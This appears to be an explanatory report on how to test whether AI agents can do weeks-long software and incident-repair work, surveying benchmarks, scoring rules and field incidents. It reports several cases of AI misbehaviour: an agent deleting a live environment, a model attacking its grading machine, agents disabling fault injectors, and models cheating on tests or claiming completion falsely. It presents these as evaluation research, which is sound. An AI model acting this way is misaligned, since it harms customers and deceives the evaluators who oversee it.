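Most published systems leave the change to a person. Zhao and colleagues examined 22 systems based on language models and found that 14 only give advice and six can investigate but not change anything. The other two can make changes, within tight restrictions. Zhao and colleagues argue that showing a benefit requires a trial that compares recovery times and side effects on a live service with and without the agent, and neither system has been through one. Such a trial could be a canary release, with the agent in charge of a small part of the service.

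Meta has automated much of the investigation but keeps an engineer in charge of the fix. ByteByteGo's *How Meta Turned Debugging Into a Product* describes Meta's system DrP, which 300 teams use and which runs 50,000 analyses a day. Engineers write each investigation as an ordinary program that colleagues review and test, so DrP is not a language-model agent. In the article's example, DrP traces a rise in errors to a changed setting in a storage service and creates a task to reverse the change. An engineer then reviews the analysis and approves the reversal.

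Amazon reportedly had an outage after giving an agent more freedom. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes a Financial Times report that engineers at Amazon Web Services let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in mid-December 2025. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a tool that customers use to calculate costs was out of service for 13 hours. The newspaper cites four unnamed people familiar with the matter.

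In March 2026 the Financial Times also reported on outages in Amazon's online shop. A briefing note for engineers listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors behind a "trend of incidents", and said that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer's approval for such changes. This is weaker evidence about autonomous deployment, because an engineer may have written the code with an AI tool and then released it themselves. We can't calculate a failure rate from either report, because neither gives the number of AI-assisted changes that caused no trouble.

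Orosz blames the engineers for the Kiro outage because they apparently gave the agent overly broad permissions. He adds that agents can cause damage in ways developers don't expect. For a test of autonomous work, blame matters less than whether the agent could have recognized that deleting the environment was a bad idea.

### Incidents of hours and a criterion of weeks

The 13-hour outage lasted much longer than the 30 to 90 minutes that the benchmarks allow an agent. A four-week version of SRE-Marathon would last almost 450 times as long as the original, but it might contain only short tasks, as a month of forty small repairs would.

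Deploying a fix can take weeks when its effects take that long to appear. If the repaired payment service still leaked 0.01 GB an hour, it would run for almost 17 days before slowing down. A change to a monthly billing program gets only one real trial a month. The blogger ezyang argues in *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* that an agent that learns on the job would face the same limit as people, because it can't gain experience of putting a feature into production until it has done so, "however long that takes".

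Mitigating a problem can be much faster than repairing it, as Steve Newman's search index shows. Switching the index off would have relieved the Bigtable servers within minutes, but the team would have had no search function to launch, and finding the cause still took months. An agent could therefore meet a criterion that requires only a mitigation by turning the product off. For the test to require weeks of work, the criterion must require the service to keep doing its job and specify how long the examiner will watch it.

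### Permissions and realism

The main argument for limiting what an agent may do is that it will make mistakes during a test, and on a real system those mistakes harm customers. Limits also protect the test itself. In an early version of Incident-Arena that left out information the agent needed for its submission, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading machine by sending it data with hidden code, which the machine ran. According to Clark and colleagues, an agent in AIOpsLab or ITBench can find and disable the programs that introduce the faults.

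Limits on an agent's actions make the test less like the job. If an agent can change only four settings, the repair must be among them, and the agent can try each in turn. Limits can also hinder a repair. In one SRE-Marathon run, Claude Code identified the faulty service, made two useless changes and then tried a third, which the benchmark's rules blocked. It eventually rolled the service back, which was the right remedy, but too little time remained for the repair to count.

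An agent that is unable to delete an environment can't show that it would choose not to. A test with safe permissions might never have revealed the kind of mistake Kiro reportedly made. SRE-Marathon partly addresses this by recording attempts at forbidden operations even when it blocks them. A single attempt halves the score for the run, and none of the agents made one.

Engineers also have limits on what they can do alone, as Amazon's approval rule shows, but they can ask somebody with more authority. A test could include a person who holds the additional permissions and answers the agent's requests. This would be closer to an engineer's job than unlimited access or a fixed list of commands. But a person who turns down bad requests does part of the agent's work, so the examiner would have to count those refusals against the agent. Scott Shambaugh gave similar help when he told his agent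 that the chart was still wrong.

Another option is to give the agent full permissions on a copy of the service with simulated users. That would work for the payment leak, which any steady stream of payments would expose. It would work less well for the search index fault, which simulated users would reproduce only if the test's designers already knew about the few hundred files that cause it.

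## What agents have completed on projects of days to months

The incident benchmarks give an agent 90 minutes at most. Other benchmarks set work that would probably take a person weeks, and agents have finished some of it. But in most of this work, the agent builds a program to an exact description and has tests to check its progress. It rarely has to diagnose failures in a system that other people built.

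### Rebuilding a program without seeing its code

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research institute Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent has to recreate one of 25 existing programs, which range from small utilities to programming language interpreters. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a copy of the program that it can run but not read, and it has no internet access. Its version must produce exactly the same output as the original on every test, including the tests it never sees, which make up 34% of the total on average.

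To rebuild a calendar program, for example, the agent could run the original for February 1900, check whether it prints 28 or 29 days, and write its own leap-year rule to match.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, in 14 hours for $251. The best rebuilds failed one of 2,001 tests, which Epoch AI considers near-perfect. Epoch AI believes the same job would take an engineer without AI 2 to 17 weeks (80 to 680 working hours).

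Nobody measured that time. Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, says in an Epoch AI podcast that the human times are guesses. He calls his own estimate of several weeks for another program of 16,000 lines "extremely speculative".

According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 had a solve rate of 56% when asked to rebuild existing programs, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5 and 32% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Every model reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none fully rebuilt any of the largest. Failed versions still typically passed at least 90% of the tests. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%.

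The 19 days in the article's title refer to a run on one of the largest programs. The run cost $2,600 and had no human involvement. It apparently did not fully succeed, since no model fully rebuilt a program of that size. The gotree run is better evidence of ability, although it lasted only about a thirtieth as long.

*MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results in April as evidence that AI could do "some weeks-long coding tasks", and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the benchmark's full launch in June. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat*, an essay that criticizes METR's measurements, METR's side explains that the benchmark was partly saturated while its developers were still building it, because agents could already solve many of the tasks. They add that the new tasks turned out to be less similar to the ones already in METR's suite.

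The models may also have seen the original programs during training, because the code is public. Epoch AI checked for signs of memorization. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on others that did, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the successes, but it may have helped.

### Building from standards and descriptions

*SWE-AGI* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the risk that agents rely on memorized code by using MoonBit, a new programming language with little published code. In each of its 22 tasks, the agent writes a program, such as a reader for web pages or a decoder for compressed files. It works from published standards and must fit its code to an interface set by the researchers. It sees 10% of the tests and can keep submitting versions until one passes the hidden tests.

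GPT-5.3-Codex solved 19 of the 22 tasks, made up of all 14 easy and medium ones and five of the eight hard ones. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 15. On the hard tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex took 1.7 hours on average, while Opus 4.6 took 5.7 hours.

Zhang and colleagues estimate that the tasks would take an experienced developer weeks or months, but they call their workload figures rough. The estimate looks too high for the easiest tasks. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a reader for CSV files, a simple format for tables, in 13 minutes, using only 467 lines of code.

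The 20 tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are more varied. They include porting Kubernetes from one programming language to another, building a working copy of Slack, and training a small language model. The engineers who wrote the tasks estimated that they would take an expert 40 to 400 hours.

The agents had between two and ten hours. The longest limit was a quarter of the shortest human estimate, so an agent had to work at least four times as fast as a person to finish any task. Desai and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model and harness, with five attempts at each task. The best combination succeeded in fewer than 30% of its attempts.

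An attempt used 27.2 million tokens on average, a token being a short piece of text such as part of a word. This number greatly exaggerates how much the agent writes, because the harness sends the model the earlier record again at each step. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The final record is one million tokens long, but the model has processed about 500 million tokens to produce it:

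1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 1,000) = 500,500,000

In SWE-Marathon, the models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens. Token use also depends heavily on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 4.8 million tokens per attempt in Codex and 0.4 million in Terminus 2, an open-source harness. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of how long or difficult a project is.

### Projects that start with something broken

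Diagnosis plays a larger part in two other benchmarks. One is *LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026), whose 20 tasks include fixing bugs, building programs, adding features and restructuring code. The average expert time, which the task records list as an estimate, is more than 1,000 minutes, or about two working days.

Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the best success rate, 16.7%. The score is low partly because the researchers first tested Codex on 958 computer science assignments and 50 workflows from real research and engineering, then removed the tasks it handled well. The success rate therefore doesn't apply to two-day jobs in general.

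*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) contains 46 tasks. Many start from a complete project that the researchers deliberately broke, such as mapping software for a robot or a program that detects floods in satellite images. The agent has 90 minutes to find and repair the faults. Hidden tests then run the repaired program on harder data, with missing values or renamed fields.

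Li and colleagues divide each task into parts and give partial credit:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_Kr_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

Here r is the score for one part, from 0 to 1, and w is its weight. An agent that repairs four of five equally weighted parts scores 0.8, which is below the 0.95 needed to pass. Grok 4.5 passed 28.3% of the tasks and earned a perfect score on 19.6% of its attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 each passed 15.2% of the tasks.

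| Benchmark | Human effort | Time for the agent | Best success rate | Diagnosis, questions to people and deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MirrorCode, 25 programs | Weeks for some and months for the largest, estimated | No limit, 19 days in one run | 56%, Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent debugs only its own program |
| SWE-AGI, 22 programs | Weeks to months, estimated | No limit, 42 hours in one run | 86.4%, GPT-5.3-Codex | Agent debugs only its own program |
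| SWE-Marathon, 20 tasks | 40 to 400 hours, estimated | Limit of 2 to 10 hours | Under 30% | Agent mainly debugs its own program |
| LongCLI-Bench, 20 tasks | More than 1,000 minutes on average, estimated | 9 to 30 minutes used on average | 16.7%, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Some bug fixing, questions in a separate experiment, services only in a test environment |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 46 tasks | Not given | Limit of 90 minutes | 28.3%, Grok 4.5 | Much diagnosis and repair, no questions or live deployment |

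All these scores come from models older than GPT-6 Astra. SWE-AGI and LongCLI-Bench tested models from early 2026 or before, so current agents may do considerably better on them.

### How long runs fail

An agent that works for hours can make hundreds of changes, and a later change can break something an earlier one got right. If each change had a 1% chance of doing unnoticed damage, the chance of making 100 changes without any such damage would be 0.99^100, or about 37%.

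LongCLI-Bench measures this kind of damage with tests that the program passes before the agent starts. After its changes, Claude Opus 4.6 scored an average of 99.1% on these tests. But it kept all of them passing in only 78.3% of its runs, so roughly one run in five broke something that had worked.

Feng and colleagues also inspected 50 failed runs by hand. Agents often made a superficial change, reran the same command, got the same error and repeated this until they ran out of steps. Some attributed a problem in the test environment to the code and edited code that was working. In long runs, agents forgot earlier instructions. Simple coding mistakes were rarely the main problem.

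The logs from SWE-Marathon contain similar loops. One agent issued the same command 877 times in a row. Claude Code succeeded in 41.9% of runs with the shortest stretches of repetition and 3.2% of those with the longest. Repetition may be a result of difficulty as much as a cause of failure, because an agent is more likely to repeat itself on a task it can't do.

Time limits cause many failures too. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 79% of unsuccessful runs ended because they reached the 90-minute limit. Li and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble budgeting their time, but the limit also makes the benchmark a test of speed, and a slow agent could still be capable of the work. A little more time would probably not have rescued most of these runs, though, since each model's unfinished runs scored between 0.10 and 0.35 on average.

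Other agents stopped too soon. Li and colleagues found 14 runs in which the agent stopped with time left after reaching at least three-quarters of the possible score. On one task, seven models stopped with scores between 0.80 and 0.87 and about 20 minutes remaining. They had fixed the visible errors but hadn't looked hard enough for hidden ones.

SWE-AGI shows how much persistence can matter. One of its tasks is to build a program that reads JavaScript code. GPT-5.3-Codex submitted its final version after 45 minutes, and it passed 108 of 618 tests. GPT-5.2-Codex, an older model, worked for 42 hours and wrote more than 33,000 lines. When the researchers evaluated its work at that point, it passed 604 tests, though both attempts count as failures.

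An agent can avoid false claims of completion only if it checks its work well. Desai and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 526 failures and found weak checking in 524. They think better testing could plausibly have exposed the defects before the agent submitted its work. The agent tried to cheat in 15.4% of these failures, which is a problem for the judge as well as the agent.

### Summaries, notes and parallel agents

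On long projects, agents also spend much of their effort working out what they have already built. On SWE-AGI's hard tasks, reading and inspecting code made up 41.4% of GPT-5.3-Codex's recorded actions and 64.6% of GPT-5.2-Codex's. An agent may have to do this several times a day, whenever its context window fills up, much as a person would after a month away from a large program.

When a context window fills up, harnesses summarize the earlier record or pass notes to a fresh agent. The evidence on summaries is mixed. In SWE-Marathon, none of the 71 scored Terminus 2 attempts that used a summary succeeded, while 8.9% of the others did. At that rate, about six of the 71 would have succeeded. This doesn't prove that summaries do harm, because an agent that is already struggling works longer and is more likely to need one.

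Agents in MirrorCode also rely on summaries, yet they sometimes succeed after processing many times more text than fits in their context window. In the Epoch AI podcast, Adamczewski attributes this to tasks being specified so precisely that the agent can tell how much it has completed. It can run the visible tests at any time. Suppose 1,700 of 2,000 tests pass and all 300 failures involve dates. A fresh agent can learn this in a few minutes, even if the summary left it out.

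The tests thus preserve part of what an agent would otherwise have to remember. Steve Newman's team had nothing comparable when it searched for the cause of the overloaded search index. It could see that the servers were still overloaded, but that didn't show which explanations it had already ruled out. An agent in that position would depend much more on the quality of its notes.

Running several agents in parallel can help because each has to keep track of only part of the project. If a program fails 3,600 tests, 50 agents can take 72 each. Somebody still has to combine their changes, and a change that repairs one part can break another.

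Parallel agents help less with a single unexplained fault. In the search-index case, 50 agents could have written the logging code for many guesses at once and put it all into one release, but they would still have had to wait a week or two for the data.

### Bun, a C compiler and a browser

Some companies and engineers have used these methods on projects larger than any that agents have solved in MirrorCode. Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, covered 535,496 lines of code and took 11 days. One engineer supervised about 50 automated workflows.

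This is almost 49,000 lines a day, far more than one person could read carefully, so the engineer had to rely mainly on automatic checks. Bun's existing test suite could show where the new version behaved differently, and the old code settled most questions about what the new version should do. Epoch AI hides the original code in MirrorCode because an agent that had it could translate a program piece by piece without working out a structure of its own.

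In the port, agents wrote and corrected an amount of code that would have taken a team of people a long time. People supplied the design, the tests and the supervision. The port is strong evidence that agents can sustain a large amount of work, but weaker evidence that they can decide what work to do.

At Anthropic, Nicholas Carlini had a team of agents work in parallel to write a C compiler, which translates C code into instructions a computer can run. A new C compiler is unusually easy to check because its developers can compile the same code with an established compiler and compare the results. SWE-Marathon includes a similar task that checks the new compiler against GCC, a widely used compiler, in 896 tests.

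A person also decided when the compiler was finished. Adamczewski's impression is that Carlini stopped because progress was stagnating and the agents were introducing bugs when they tried to make the compiled programs run faster. He adds that Carlini may have reached his budget, which Adamczewski puts at up to $20,000. Either way, the agents had not matched GCC, and the experiment doesn't show whether they could have.

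Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has used long-running agents to build a web browser. In a post that Desai and colleagues cite, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, says it rebuilt the web framework Next.js with AI in a week. Browsers and web frameworks have detailed public documentation and existing versions to compare against.

Anthropic and Cursor sell coding agents and choose which projects to publicize, so these examples don't show how often such projects fail. None of them started with an unexplained fault in a live service. An engineer asking agents to find the cause of the search-index overload could not have given them a finished answer to copy or thousands of tests to pass.

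### How much help agents need

Feng and colleagues tested several kinds of help on LongCLI-Bench. In one version, a person gave the agent a plan without any code. In another, the agent could choose to ask for help up to three times, and a person explained what to do next but refused requests for code. In a third, the agent had no human help but received its test results and could try again, for three rounds in total.

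| Help given | Success, GPT-5.3-Codex | Success, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Test results between rounds | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| Plan from a person | 41.7% | 58.3% |
| Advice on request | 45.0% | 58.3% |
| Plan and advice on request | 50.0% | 61.7% |

Every kind of help at least doubled the success rate. With a plan, Opus 4.6 took 15.4 minutes on average, slightly less than without help, while three rounds with test results took 43.8 minutes. Planning was therefore a large part of what the agent could not do alone.

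Agents had similar success rates with human help and with test results. Opus 4.6's success rate was 3.3 percentage points higher with advice on request than with test results, a difference of two runs out of 60. Good tests, if somebody has written them, can apparently replace much of the help a person would give.

The experiment is one of the few in which agents decide when to question a person. Opus 4.6 asked for help 2.4 times per task on average. But the people answering had a good idea of what the agent should do next, and their job was to show it how to reach the solution. In a company, a colleague may know only one relevant fact, and the agent would have to work out whom to ask. The results therefore measure the value of supervision better than they measure an agent's skill at gathering information.

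OpenAI's own research staff give their agents a lot of help too. The company reported in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. In October, its agents succeeded at 35% of such tasks. If over half of those successes also needed intervention, the agents completed fewer than 18% of the tasks by themselves.

This contrasts with a 14-hour run that rebuilds a program that would take weeks of human work. The tasks differ in how much is clear at the start. The agent that rebuilt gotree could check any doubt against the original program, while a researcher's assignment may leave out what the researcher wants or contain a mistake, so someone has to notice when the agent goes off course and correct it.

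### Newman's forecast for 2027

In his 2023 discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo, Newman, writing as snewman, used the example of a week-long software project. He thought problems such as losing coherence over long tasks and failing to debug complex code were unlikely to be well solved in a "usable-in-the-field form by 2027". He was less confident about 2030.

He had two main reasons. The first was that models learn from enormous amounts of text, but hardly any of it records how people work through a problem for a week or debug a complex program. He also doubted that developers could make up for a model's missing memory with additions such as stored notes and repeated prompts, which he considered too rigid for messy real situations. Kokotajlo thought a few years of tinkering might make such workarounds good enough.

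Kokotajlo has turned out to be right about well-specified projects. Harnesses still summarize old records and prompt the model repeatedly, and an agent using this method rebuilt gotree in 14 hours. MirrorCode and SWE-AGI now provide many demonstrations of models completing substantial software projects in a friendly laboratory environment. Newman had asked why nobody had shown even one such project if models were nearly ready for practical use.

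However, the forecast was about use in the field, where it has held up better. On SWE-AGI, GPT-5.3-Codex exceeded the 80% success rate in Newman's proposed bet, but the tasks came with published standards, a fixed interface and tests. Agents remain far below 80% on the repair tasks of Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench and in OpenAI's own research work.

Newman's "by 2027" also meant four years from the time of writing, so agents have until late 2027. They could prove him wrong by then at the current pace, since the success rate of OpenAI's agents on tasks of four to eight hours more than doubled between March and October 2026. To do so, a company would need to show that its agents finish most week-long jobs, including the debugging, without an engineer stepping in. OpenAI's agents can't yet do this with jobs that take a person one day.

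## How a pass would be judged

Tracing and fixing a single month-long fault proves only that an agent can do it. To claim that the agent does such work dependably, an examiner has to decide which tasks count, how much help and money the agent gets, how many attempts it may make, who judges the result and how many successes are enough. An examiner who makes these decisions after seeing the results can choose whether many agents pass or fail.

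### How many tasks

Suppose the pass mark is an 80% success rate, and the examiner wants to be 95% confident that the agent meets it. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 80% passes n independent tasks in a row with probability 0.8^n. The examiner needs enough tasks to make such a streak unlikely:

0.8^n ≤ 0.05

If tasks are independent, a system with an 80% success rate would pass 13 in a row 5.5% of the time (0.8^13) and 14 in a row 4.4% of the time. It therefore takes at least 14 straight passes to rule out a success rate of 80% or lower at the 5% significance level. More generally, a perfect record on n tasks rules out success rates below 0.05^(1/n), which is about 55% for five tasks and 5% for one.

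A test that allows no failures is hard on good agents. One that succeeds 90% of the time would pass all 14 tasks only 23% of the time. Allowing a failure or two is fairer but requires more tasks:

| Failures allowed | Tasks needed | Chance that a 90% agent passes | Chance that a 95% agent passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 23% | 49% |
| 1 | 22 | 34% | 70% |
| 2 | 30 | 41% | 81% |

Collecting one human baseline for each of 14 month-long tasks would take 14 person-months. It could take longer, because only about half of the attempts at METR's longer tasks succeeded. At that rate, 14 successful baselines would take about 27 attempts. METR's baselines took much less work because the tasks behind its original time horizon mostly took contractors eight hours or less, according to its February progress report. One person could finish 14 eight-hour tasks in less than three weeks.

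One baseline is also only a rough measure of a task's length, because people work at very different speeds, as the gap between METR's contractors and the maintainers of its code showed. If about two-thirds of programmers finish in between half and twice the typical time, a task that took one programmer a month could have a typical time of anywhere from a week to four months. Over 14 tasks these errors partly cancel out, and the examiner would know the typical length of the whole set to within a factor of about 1.4.

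Adding more tasks doesn't help if the programmers are the wrong comparison group. Witkin objects that METR estimated how long humans take on tasks from a small, biased sample of its staff's peers.

### Which tasks

The same agent can get a different result on a different set of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026). METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty.

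The sample-size formula also assumes that the tasks are independent examples of the work in question. Running one task many times doesn't meet this condition. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra attempt a simulated attack on a company network 12 times, and that it succeeded every time. Twelve successes support a rate of at least 78% on that simulation, but they are weak evidence about other networks. A setup error had also given the model more access than the researchers intended, and repeating the test couldn't average the error out because every run started from the same setup.

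For debugging, an examiner could draw 14 faults at random from a company's records of problems that each took its engineers about a month. Fourteen faults in one database would be a poor substitute, because an agent might know that database unusually well.

### Help, attempts and budget

The harness can greatly affect a model's score. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with the benchmark's neutral harness, and 99.9% with a harness that Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes as proprietary and inaccessible to rival developers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that models' scores on one coding benchmark rose significantly after Epoch upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits in February 2026.

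Testing each agent with the best harness its developer can build matches how customers would use it, but a common harness is better for comparing models. Either can be fair, as long as the examiner doesn't switch to whichever gives the higher score. Human help matters at least as much as the choice of harness. On LongCLI-Bench, a plan written by a person more than doubled the agents' success rate, so a test of autonomous work has to specify what any human colleagues know and what they may tell the agent.

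Extra attempts also lower the standard. If an agent may try each task three times and the examiner counts the best attempt, it needs a success rate of only 42% per attempt to complete 80% of tasks:

1 − (1 − 0.42)³ ≈ 0.80

Entering many versions of a model is a less obvious form of retrying. An agent with a true success rate of exactly 80% has a 4.4% chance of passing all 14 tasks. If a company tested 20 such versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passed would be 59%. A company that announced only the successful version would appear to have strong evidence.

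The time limit matters more than the spending limit. A tight time limit can make a test measure speed instead of ability, as in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, whereas even Epoch AI's 19-day run probably cost much less than paying an engineer to do the same work.

### Hidden tests

Hidden tests are easy to run and apply the same standard to every agent, but they can reject correct work or accept incomplete work. OpenAI found both problems in two widely used sets of coding tasks.

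The first set, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems from SWE-bench. OpenAI selected them in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, after three engineers checked each candidate. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. At least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

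In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and required details that a correct solution didn't need. In one problem, which concerns a program that draws diagrams of Python code, the tests import a function called "get_annotation". That name appears nowhere in the problem description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. For example, a change to a mathematics library fixed three faults, and the tests checked all three, but the agent received a description of only one.

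The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set. If nobody could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best models had already reached 80.9%, so their scores could hardly have risen further.

Contamination made the scores even harder to interpret. Every leading model that OpenAI checked could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that wasn't explicitly specified in the description, and the model's reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced that parameter. Narrow tests can therefore reward an agent that remembers a project's history over one that works out a valid solution.

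OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer study. A review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 broken tasks, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, found 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation.

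*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a report of an independent audit of the whole set, puts the share of broken tasks lower, at 15% to 24%. It counts tasks made unsolvable by ambiguities or narrow tests, whereas OpenAI also counts tasks with tests so lax that an incomplete repair can pass. OpenAI's engineers considered lax tests the most common fault, found in 9.4% of tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score 70%, so a model that scores 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones too.

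Broken tasks would do more damage in a small test. If 16% of tasks rejected all correct work, a perfect agent would have only a 9% chance of passing 14 out of 14. Human baselines offer some protection, because the examiner can spot a broken task when a programmer solves the problem but still fails the hidden tests. This is a good reason to pay for baselines even where rough estimates of task length would otherwise be enough.

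Automatic scoring also limits which tasks an examiner can use. Witkin quotes METR's own warning that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgments. For example, hidden tests are better suited to evaluating a compiler than a decision about whether to roll back a release.

### Credit for partial progress

A test that records only success or failure wastes information when each task takes a month. Partial credit can distinguish an agent that nearly finished from one that never found the right file. But an average score of 80% could come from an agent that completes four-fifths of every job and finishes none, or from one that finishes four jobs out of five and makes no progress on the fifth.

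Diagnosis is particularly hard to score with partial credit. An engineer who rules out nine of ten possible causes of a server overload has made real progress, but the servers are still overloaded. An examiner can use partial credit to learn where agents fail and still require a complete repair for a pass.

### Acceptance by the people who run the project

An alternative is to ask the maintainers of a software project whether they would accept the agent's change. They can notice problems that tests miss, such as code that works but will be hard to maintain.

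METR first compared tests with human review in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of a small set of tasks, but METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes and considered none of them ready to add to the project as they stood (*Research Update*, 2025). The tasks were large, with the original human changes averaging over 500 lines of code.

METR's follow-up, *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used smaller changes, averaging about 17 lines. Four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes by five models without knowing who or what had written them. They would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistent reviewing.

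The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates were about 24 percentage points below the test scores.

Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the change broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem. METR doesn't conclude that agents can't produce acceptable work, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually revise a change after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented some of the complaints. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better.

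The 68% figure is a serious problem for using acceptance as a pass mark. If each decision were independent, a programmer whose work had a 68% chance of acceptance would get through 14 reviews in a row about once in 200 tries. An examiner could allow a round or two of revisions, use several reviewers for each change, or require the agent to do as well as people, with the same reviewers judging both blind.

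### Expert review and the independence of the judge

Expert reviewers can judge work that has no maintainers, such as an explanation of why a service failed. OpenAI favors this approach for GDPval, its set of professional tasks. Experts write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. OpenAI calls the method resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

An employer's standard is stricter in some ways than a benchmark's. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work and that none met its standard for employees, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. But employers can differ in what they expect, and Lee notes that people may disagree about whether a job was done well even after it is finished.

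Reviewers can also miss faults that appear only in use. A change that leaks a little memory can look correct to someone reading the code, and Dan Luu initially found Codex's fabricated video convincing. To judge a repair to a live service, the examiner needs to monitor the service as well as read the code.

Judges should also have no stake in the result. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR says that it didn't change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR (2026) therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

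### How cheating changes a result

The same evaluation shows how much can depend on one scoring rule. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits faults in the test environment, or uses methods the task forbids, instead of solving the problem as intended. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and it calculated the model's 50% time horizon in three ways:

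| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

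The same choice could decide the result of a 14-task test. Suppose an agent completes nine tasks honestly, fails two and cheats on three. Its success rate is 64% if cheating counts as failure, 82% if the examiner discards the three tasks it cheated on, and 86% if cheating counts as success.

For autonomous work, counting a run with cheating as a failure is the best of the three choices, because an employer who asked for a repair didn't get one. But a failing mark doesn't show whether the agent could have done the job honestly. To find out, the examiner would have to close the loophole and rerun the task, applying the same rule to every agent. METR adds that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the instructions should make clear which methods are off limits. Undetected cheating still inflates the score under any scoring rule.

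### A measure that defeats itself

Private tasks and expert judges are expensive, while open-source projects produce new problems for free. One of Steve Newman's milestones in Second Thoughts was the percentage of open issues in these projects that an AI could resolve. He liked the measure because it was clearly defined and directly connected to useful work, but he noticed that once AI can close the easy issues, people will use it to do so. The issues still open will be those AI can't resolve, so its score will stay close to zero however much it improves.

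Suppose a project receives 100 issues a month and AI can resolve 30 of them. Once users have used AI to resolve those 30, only the 70 it can't resolve remain on the list, so its score is zero. If a better model can resolve 60, the list shrinks to 40 and the score soon returns to zero.

David Glazer, who commented on Newman's draft, suggested instead measuring the share of closed issues that AI had resolved without human help, a measure that rises as AI improves. If people closed another 20 issues in the first month, AI's share would be 30 out of 50, or 60%. If people closed 20 in the second case too, it would be 60 out of 80, or 75%.

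However, this measure can't test a particular new model, because it reflects the combined effect of all the AI tools in general use. Newman calls it a noisy indicator that lags behind events. It also depends on how many issues people choose to close. If the volunteers in the first month had closed only five issues, AI's share would have been 86% with no improvement in AI. A thousand corrected typos would count for more than one month-long diagnosis unless the examiner weighted issues by the effort they required.

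Newman also considered freezing a set of issues as they stood on one day. This keeps the difficulty constant, but solutions can leak into training data, and the maintainers who would judge the work may change. METR's merge study used a similar setup, in which current maintainers reviewed changes to old copies of their projects. They rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had once accepted.

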